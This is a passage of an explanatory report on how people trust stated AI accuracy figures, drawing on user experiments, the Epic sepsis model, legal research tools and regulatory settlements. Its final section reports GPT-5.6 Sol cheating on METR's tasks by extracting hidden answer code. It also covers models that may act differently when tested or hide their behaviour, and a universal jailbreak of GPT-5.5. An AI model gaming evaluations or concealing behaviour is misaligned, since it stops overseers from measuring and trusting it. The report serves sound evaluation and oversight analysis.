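People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than other participants did. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Halfway through, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference at either stage.

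Average agreement with the model rose in every group, even among people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it achieve 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model in the first half, and further analysis suggested that people were comparing the model with themselves rather than with its stated accuracy. An inflated figure may therefore do little damage to a system's reputation as long as the system outperforms the person using it.

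However, trust may not grow when a model falls far short of its stated accuracy. In a second experiment, with 757 people, some read that the model was 90% accurate and then learned that it had got only 55% right. Even those who had done worse than the model didn't clearly increase their trust in it.

Seeing a model perform badly reduces the influence of its stated accuracy, but may not remove it. In the second experiment, after people learned that the model had scored 100%, those who had read a stated figure of 90% still followed it more than those who had read 60%. After a score of 55%, Yin and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people and stated figures of 50% and 90%, the stated figure still had an effect even after a score of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap between the two figures made the effect easier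 to detect.

People also weigh a stated accuracy figure against other information. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the dating task with 1,224 people and also showed them the model's confidence in each prediction, meaning its estimate of the chance that the prediction was right. They varied the confidence scores, the stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and the accuracy that people learned of halfway through (55% or 95%).

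People's belief in the model's predictions rose much less than its stated accuracy. Before any feedback, in the groups whose model would turn out to be 55% accurate, increasing the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% raised belief by only 2.7 percentage points. High confidence scores raised it by 7.2 points but had no reliable effect on whether people followed the predictions. Participants may have anchored on the confidence score because they gave their own belief on the same scale from 0 to 1.

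Rechkemmer and Yin report the size of each effect after feedback as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals:

| What differed | Belief that predictions were right | Agreement with the model | Switching to its answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy, 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy, 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
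| High or low confidence | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

If the data follow a bell curve, a d of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen person who read 90% has about a 55% chance of switching more often than a randomly chosen person who read 60%. For observed accuracy, with a d of 0.75, the corresponding chance is about 70%. The observed figures were 40 points apart and the stated ones only 30, but that isn't enough to explain the difference. A high stated accuracy also increased switching more when the model went on to do well.

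### How far should 20 cases change someone's mind?

Both studies gave people results from only 20 cases, and both sets of researchers worried that people might read too much into them. A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Treat the developer's claim as if it were experience that the reader already had, worth a certain number of cases, and then add the new cases:

new estimate = (weight × claimed accuracy + number correct) / (weight + number of new cases).

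Suppose the claims handler has read that a system is 90% accurate, checks 20 forms and finds 12 correct. If she gives the claim the weight of 50 cases, her new estimate is

(50 × 0.90 + 12) / (50 + 20) ≈ 81%.

If she gives it the weight of only 10 cases, the estimate is

(10 × 0.90 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 70%.

This illustrates how someone could combine the two kinds of evidence. The experimenters didn't use it as a model, and it doesn't describe what their participants did.

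The weight is hard to choose because it should depend on how similar the developer's test was to the handler's work, as well as on how large it was. If the developer tested the system on 5,000 forms and she gave the claim the weight of 5,000 cases, her own 20 forms would leave her estimate at 89.9%. That would make sense only if her forms were just like the developer's.

Her result is evidence that they differ. A system that was 90% accurate on her forms would get 12 or fewer out of 20 right only about 0.04% of the time, unless she had picked out the difficult ones. It would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so the 80% score that people saw in the first dating experiment gave them little reason to reject a claim of 90%.

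### Accuracy from memory

In the dating experiments, participants saw the observed accuracy on a screen instead of working it out themselves, so they were comparing two reported numbers. Few people who use AI at work get such a tally, so they have to judge accuracy from the mistakes they notice and remember.

People can tell a very good system from a very bad one. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants trusted classifiers with 97% accuracy more than those with 76%, and those with 3% least. Finer differences are harder to judge, partly because some mistakes are more memorable than others.

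Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested whether correcting a system changes how accurate it seems. The 153 participants looked at 90 photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces, with mistakes in 18 of them. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also had to fix the boxes and believed the system would learn from their corrections.

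The people who made corrections judged the system to be less accurate and trusted it less. This happened whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more when it improved after their corrections. They think the effort of fixing mistakes made those mistakes easier to remember.

The effects were modest, explaining 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust. The same people corrected the system and believed it was learning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Still, it suggests one way colleagues can come to disagree about the same software. A handler who corrects Astra's forms all day may rate it as less accurate than a supervisor who only counts the bad forms would.

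The kind of mistake also matters. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), 225 people read short sentences about what a shopper wanted to buy and checked whether an unnamed source had correctly labelled each one as describing a laptop or a jacket. Some sentences were easy to classify, such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood, while others were nearly impossible, such as one about wanting "a new cheap one".

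Three groups of 45 people each saw labels for 30 sentences. Eight labels were wrong, so the true accuracy was always 73%. On average, people estimated the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones, and 78% when they were on impossible ones. People often accepted labels they were unsure about. In the group with mistakes on the impossible sentences, participants agreed with 67% of the ten labels for those sentences, though only two were right. But a set of perfect labels seemed less accurate when it included unclear sentences.

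Observed accuracy may not correct an inflated score, because users notice some mistakes more easily than others. If Astra puts a customer's surname in the wrong box, the handler will see it at once. If it misreads an obscure exclusion in the policy, she may not notice, even though that mistake could cost far more. Users would then think the system was most accurate on the work they were least able to check.

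People may also judge false alarms and missed cases differently. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an earlier study of software that found meeting requests in emails. Users thought the software was less accurate when its designers had tuned it to avoid false alarms than when they had tuned it to avoid missed requests. Users of other applications might have the opposite preference.

### From one task to another

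A stated accuracy is always measured on particular tasks, and deployers often want to use a system for different ones. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how people form expectations about one question after seeing an answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

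For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were consistent enough for software to predict from the text of the questions. The researchers used these predictions to study what happens when people give a model only the work they expect it to do well.

They imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. On a benchmark with 100 questions of each of the three types, the calculus model scores 67% and the arithmetic model scores 33%.

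When people choose which questions to give each model, they see that the arithmetic model can't do calculus and use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. They see the other model solve hard calculus, assume it can do easy calculus too, and give it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. Since the arithmetic model gives only 100 correct answers, the other model is the better choice when mistakes do little harm. But if each wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, people would have been better off with the arithmetic model, despite its lower score.

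Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in real language models. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose for them, because people became overconfident after a short interaction. This result depends on the researchers' predictions of those choices, and nobody in the study used a model for actual work. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may fit people's expectations better or worse.

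Some of the misplaced expectations may come from "human projection", which Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) define in *Human Learning about AI* as the belief that whatever makes a task hard for people also makes it hard for AI. Participants in their study relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance on mathematics tasks, even though the two were unrelated. Even after people had seen many of the system's results, the mistake persisted and could lead them to use it too much or too little. People overused the system less when the researchers made it seem less human.

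Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave advice to parents and found that potential users reacted to how human its errors seemed. Someone who sees a chatbot make a bizarre mistake may give up on it, though the mistake may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary questions.

People also misjudge what an AI system will choose on their behalf. In a laboratory experiment with GPT-4o, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of the model's choices were closer to the choices people made themselves than to the model's actual choices.

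People also seem to expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected this even after seeing evidence against it, and that they overestimated AI systems relative to themselves. This seems to conflict with the finding that one answer rarely changes people's minds about another question, but both can be true if people start with a general impression of how capable a system is and a single answer does little to change it.

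A buyer who thinks like this could draw the wrong conclusion from an impressive score. The insurer has to check that a model can copy a policy number correctly, even if the model solves mathematics problems that defeat most graduates, because an assumption that would be reasonable about a person may not hold for a model.

People can know how accurate a system is and still not know how useful it will be. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI assistance to shorten a task by about 68 seconds on average but misjudged the time it saved. This "speedup illusion" appeared in all four task types and at both difficulty levels. The experiment didn't involve a published score, but a manager who expects a high score to mean faster work could make a similar mistake.

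### What lay people can tell us about deployers

The participants in these experiments mostly decided whether to accept a single answer. A deployer first has to decide whether to buy the system, often with little or no experience of using it. In the dating experiments, the stated figure had the most influence when participants had similarly little experience, so a published score could affect a purchase more than it affects daily use.

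Yin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that more closely resembled a purchase. People chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. They paid most attention to the amount of training data, who had made the model, and its stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant. A procurement team comparing products in a spreadsheet could easily do the same, though it would have more time and more at stake.

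The size of these effects will probably be different for professionals, who know the work, may have a budget for tests, and can lose more than ten cents on a wrong answer. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which domain experts were more likely than novices to check a system's outputs before relying on them. But the research on doctors shows that people who know the work can still be bad with percentages. The clinicians surveyed about computer models ranked personal experience first among the things that would make them trust a result, which fits the strong effect of observed accuracy in the experiments.

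Accuracy is also harder to observe in a language model that writes letters or summarises claims than in a classifier with two possible answers. People may never find out whether a particular summary was right, so the stated figure could influence them for longer than it did in the dating experiments, where everyone learned the model's score after 20 cases.

Even when users notice mistakes, the people who chose the system may not learn much from their reports. If the claims handler tells her manager only that Astra "often gets things wrong", he can't tell whether she has seen many mistakes or a few that were tiresome to fix. A count of the forms she checked and the errors she found would be more useful to both of them, although it would leave out the errors she couldn't recognise.

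## When have users trusted reported results too much?

Hospitals, law firms and private customers have used AI tools that turned out to be less accurate than their sellers claimed. The seller's claim and the results of later tests are usually clear, but how far users believed the claim is much harder to establish. For example, a hospital may switch on a prediction tool because it comes with the hospital's records software, even if nobody there has much faith in the tool's figures.

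### A warning system for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that can spot sepsis before it becomes obvious. Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

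In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 patient stays at their own hospital (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model's AUC was 63% (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It also missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

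The two AUCs differ partly because Epic and the researchers measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way can do well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor much. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public health agencies use, and ignored alerts that came after treatment began. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

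A hospital could have found this out earlier by asking Epic how it had defined a case, or by running the model on past patients, though its result might have differed from Michigan's. The first version's AUC ranged from 47% to 83% in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figure was therefore about right for some hospitals and far too high for others.

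Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and reported an AUC of 83% to 86%. This time the claim held up in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), which found AUCs of 82% to 92% in 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. All four systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients.

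But someone who knew only the AUC could still have expected too much. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out those who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, that removed 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching at most about 42% of the total.

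### Why most alarms can be false

A model can rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. Suppose a model flags 80% of the people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If 30% of patients have the condition, the share of alarms that are right is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.77.

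If only 5% have it, the share is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30.

The model is equally good in both places, but in the second it has far more healthy people to flag by mistake. A developer who tests on a sample with many sick patients can truthfully report that 77% of alarms are right, but a hospital that expects the same on its general wards will find that a much smaller share are.

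Because of this effect, the model's alarms in the 2026 study were right less often at MetroHealth in Cleveland (20%) than at Oregon Health & Science University (26%), even though its AUC was higher at MetroHealth (92% against 85%). Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the analysed visits at MetroHealth and 6.4% of those in Oregon. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model had kept its 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been right.

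The model can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. At MetroHealth, the chance of sepsis was 1.8% among all patients and 20% among those with an alarm, and checking five patients to find one with a deadly condition may be well worth it. The alarms are much less useful for predicting whether sepsis will begin within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that, for this purpose, the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each correct one.

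### When experts supply the right answers

It is often hard to find out whether a radiologist's diagnosis was right, which makes it hard to test a tool that does the same work. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months. Most of them still read scans themselves. They were considering five AI tools, all with impressive reported results:

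| Tool | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray | 0.989 |
| Finding cancer on mammograms | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists |
| Classifying lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one |
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region |

Most of these figures are AUCs, which range from 0 to 1. The managers were familiar with AUCs from judging other equipment and took them as a quick guide to how a tool compared with a specialist.

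When the hospital tried the five tools on its own scans, all of them disappointed the managers. One manager called the brain tumour outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the shortfall mainly through the managers' reactions, so its size is hard to judge.

When the managers looked for an explanation, they began to doubt the answers that the developers had scored the tools against, which for several tools were experts' opinions. Radiologists often disagree about the same scan, and hospitals use different reference atlases to judge bone age, so a tool can closely match its developer's experts and still disagree with a hospital's. The radiologists in the mammogram tool's study hadn't looked at patients' earlier scans, which would count as malpractice in ordinary work. This may have exaggerated the tool's lead over them.

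The managers had asked early on who supplied these answers and how experienced they were. They would have found the problem sooner if they had also asked how those experts worked.

The hospital's own trials had the same weakness. The hospital judged the brain tumour tool against outlines drawn by one senior radiologist, so a poor match could mean that the tool was wrong, that the radiologist was wrong, or that they followed different conventions. Waiting would answer some of these questions, but one manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn whether a scan that looked clear had missed a breast cancer.

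This is a mild case of overtrust, because the managers expected too much but realised it before adopting any of the tools. Three of the tools still went forward. A tool can fall well short of its reported accuracy and still be good enough for a modest job. The managers thought almost anything would improve on their current way of measuring brain tumours, and the chest tool would only change the order in which doctors read X-rays.

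### What counts as a hallucination?

In 2023 and 2024, the two companies that dominate American legal research began selling AI tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies' tools search a legal database, then use a language model to write an answer from the results.

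Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three of these tools. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't later pick the ones that the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to reply or gave no sources for its main points. The last column below is worked out from the other three:

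| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, have the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI often fails to give a complete answer, which keeps its rate down. A lawyer who did get a complete answer from it was more than twice as likely to be misled as one who got a complete answer from Lexis+ AI.

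LexisNexis's promise may have been narrowly true, since its links generally led to real cases. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Such errors are harder to catch than an invented case, because the lawyer has to read the source to notice them. In several cases, Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

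Lawyers could have asked each company what it meant by "hallucination" and what evidence it had. Neither company had published any evidence. Subscribers could also have tested a tool by entering the name of a made-up judge. One bad answer would disprove a claim of 100%, although it wouldn't show how often the tool fails. Measuring the failure rate took a lot of work, because the researchers had to paste in every question by hand and have people with legal training check the answers. Thomson Reuters also turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out.

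The questions were demanding, but the 22 that rested on a false premise did not make the tools look worse, since the tools were most accurate on those. Hallucinations were also common on general research questions. The percentages are out of date because LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. It is also unclear how many lawyers believed the advertising. At least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms were using some form of AI by January 2024, but that figure covers far more than these three tools.

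### Claims that regulators challenged

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of text. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) that the underlying model had been tuned only for academic writing, while customers were checking marketing copy. Its accuracy on non-academic text was about 53%.

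An FTC official said the product did no better than a coin toss, but whether that is right depends on what the 53% measures. If it is the share of AI-written texts that the tool caught, the tool might still have been useful, provided it rarely flagged human writing as AI-written. Either way, 53% is far below 98%. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. The commission approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim it makes.

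People who use such a detector usually don't know who wrote the text, so they can't tell when it is wrong. They could have tried it on 20 texts whose authors they knew. A detector that is 98% accurate would almost always get at least 17 right, while one that is 53% accurate almost never would.

This kind of check wouldn't have worked for Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts summaries of patients' records. Healthcare Dive reports that it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

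In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces and called its error-rate figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by the figures and paid nothing. But it agreed to tell hospital staff how far they should rely on its products, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*.

Confirming such a low rate by hand would take an enormous amount of reading. If the rate is per summary, someone would have to read about 300,000 summaries in a row without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that it is below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Showing that the claim is wrong could take much less. If the real rate were one in 1,000, someone who read 3,000 summaries would find at least one severe error about 95% of the time, compared with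 at most 3% of the time at the advertised rate. A hospital could also have asked Pieces how many summaries it had checked, and how.

### Conditions that recur

Several conditions made overtrust more likely in these cases, though not every case had all of them. The buyer's setting differed from the developer's test. Users learned of errors late or not at all. One headline figure represented everything the product did. Repeating the test was expensive, and the seller was the only source of results.

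The change of setting has the best support, because researchers have tested the same product in different places. The first Epic model's performance ranged from worse than guessing to as good as Epic claimed. Combining tools changes the setting too. Axios (2026) reports that hundreds of AI products for health care are claimed to be more than 90% accurate, but that most have been tested only in isolation. It also reports an analysis by the Korean scientist Kwansub Yun, which suggests that the products become less reliable when used together. If three tools are chained so that each needs the previous one's output, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. These comparisons show that accuracy changes between settings, but not whether users adjusted their trust to match.

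There is also good evidence that a single figure can leave out a lot about a model's performance. The second Epic model had a high AUC, but most of its alarms in the same patients were false. The experiments with online participants showed that people respond to a stated accuracy figure. But nobody has tested whether hospitals would have chosen differently if Epic had also told them what share of alarms were correct.

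Those experiments also support the idea that missing feedback matters, since a stated figure lost much of its influence once people had seen how the model performed. Outside the laboratory, the only evidence is individual cases, and some of them don't fit this idea. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within hours or days, yet the first Epic model spread to hundreds of hospitals. Doctors saw many false alarms, but an individual doctor can't easily work out an accuracy rate from them.

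The cases are the only evidence for the other two conditions. A bad claim is plausibly harder to expose when testing is expensive or when the seller controls access, as with Westlaw. But almost all the early results for the second Epic model came from Epic, and they held up. Researchers and regulators also tend to pick products whose claims look doubtful, so the cases can't show how often sellers are right under the same conditions. Finding that out would require testing a random sample of products on their buyers' own work.

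### Has anyone dismissed a sound result?

The opposite mistake, trusting results too little, is much harder to document. A hospital that turns down a good tool has no false alarms to count, and no regulator will investigate the decision. Many of the practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed distrusted benchmarks, but nobody checked whether the scores they set aside would have been a good guide to their work. The clearest evidence of undertrust is the hotel review experiment, in which people who saw no accuracy figure followed a good classifier's predictions too rarely.

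In the mammogram case, the hospital may have turned down a good tool because its own test was worse than the developers'. The developers had scored the tool against biopsy results, which are stronger evidence than a radiologist's opinion. The hospital's trial relied on one radiologist's judgement for most of the scans. The managers found many scans on which the tool was wrong and many on which the radiologist was, and they didn't see a clear enough benefit to go ahead.

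The second Epic model is another possible case. After Michigan's findings, a hospital had good reason to doubt Epic's next figures, but they were about right, and the new version beat the old one at all four health systems. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version. Some may have distrusted the new results, while others may have wanted to avoid the work of switching or never looked into the new version.

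## How is trust in safety and dangerous-capability evaluations different?

A hospital that doubts Epic's figures can try the sepsis model on its past patients, but it has no comparable way to check a developer's claim that a language model can't help someone design a new biological weapon. Testing that claim requires specialists and often a version of the model that customers can't get. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, along with access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

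Deployers who run their own tests may test a different model from the one they intended. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A bank that asks Opus 5.5 to attack a practice network may learn what its staff could do with the product, but not what Opus 5.5 could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

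Models that anyone can download are easier for outsiders to test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which outsiders can run themselves.

Safety results are also often reported as whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a low result is reassuring. The usual mistake with an ordinary benchmark is to trust a high score too much, but overtrusting a dangerous-capability test means taking a model's failure as proof that it lacks the ability. The evidence on this comes mainly from developers, outside testers and journalists, so it shows what deployers could read but not how much they believe it.

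### What 30 failures can rule out

Suppose testers ask a model 30 times to break into a practice network, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 9.5%. They would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

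Even a 1% success rate could matter. The testers would have about a 74% chance of seeing the model fail all 30 attempts, but an attacker who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The attempts may not be independent, either. If all 30 use the same instructions and tools, they can all fail for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI switched on two settings, and no number of attempts without those settings would have revealed the difference. The 9.5% limit holds only for the methods the testers tried, not for a better harness, further training, or a skilled person working alongside the model.

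How reassuring a clean result is depends on how likely the tests were to find the ability. Say there is a 20% chance that a new model has it. If testing would reveal the ability 80% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model still has it after a clean result is

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 0.05.

If there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and testing would reveal it only 30% of the time, a test that finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 15%. Readers can't work this out from a report that gives only the verdict, because they don't know how likely the testing was to reveal the capability. Someone who wants to misuse the model also has no reason to stick to the testers' set-up. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which makes its failure to show a capability even weaker evidence that the capability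 is absent.

Searches for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) have similar limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute couldn't properly test that version. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, accepted that the new safeguards might work but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

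### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

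| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

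It is also not obvious which figure a cautious reader should use. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Extracting hidden code is also a skill, and a worrying one in some settings, though the task was not meant to measure it.

METR still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it isn't an independent measurement.

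Some of the coverage included METR's caveats. Transformer put the problem in its headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and quoted METR's statement that none of the numbers was robust. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained to business readers how treating cheating differently changed the result, and that a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running.

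Readers miss caveats more easily when a result appears in a chart. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks this score did a lot to make progress seem to be accelerating. Readers who hovered over the model's dot on METR's website would have seen an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

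Safety results also differ from ordinary scores in that an apparent improvement can be a cause for concern. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model seemed better behaved, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its behaviour. Ruling that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says a traditional pre-release test can't provide.

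OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, which it understood to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on such information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### The verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives several verdicts, each on different grounds. METR's testing covered only one of these subjects.

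| Subject | Anthropic's verdict | Main grounds in the summary | METR's testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Treated as able to help (CB-1) | Tests showed only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 | Outside its focus |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold (CB-2) | Several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below it remain | Outside its focus |
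| Speeding up AI research | No sustained doubling of pace due to AI | Internal measures; far from replacing research staff | Five tasks |
| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Low risk | The August 2026 risk report | Not assessed |
| Cyberattacks | No sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities | Internal tests | Outside its focus |

Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. METR (2026) calls the evaluation preliminary in its summary. METR had access to the model for ten business days and didn't set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its own policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

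Someone who read only the launch post would have missed these limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions in its opening section that external evaluators, including METR and the firm Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The next sentence reports the model's excellent results on Anthropic's own alignment test. Both statements are true, but a reader could easily assume that METR had tested alignment too. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5*, which at one point attributes Anthropic's post to OpenAI, went further and described the model in a passage about safety as "tested thoroughly, including by outside evaluators".

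A procurement officer who copied "tested thoroughly" into a file would record even less information than one who copied a score. Someone who saw Astra's 72.6% might at least ask what the percentage measures.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment verdict of "low" on a long argument that readers who see only the verdict will miss. The argument has eight claims, one of which is only that harm from a certain kind of undetected misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that its models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes. The report also records changes to the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons since the previous edition, so two verdicts of "below the threshold" from different months may refer to different thresholds.

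### Had AI already doubled the pace?

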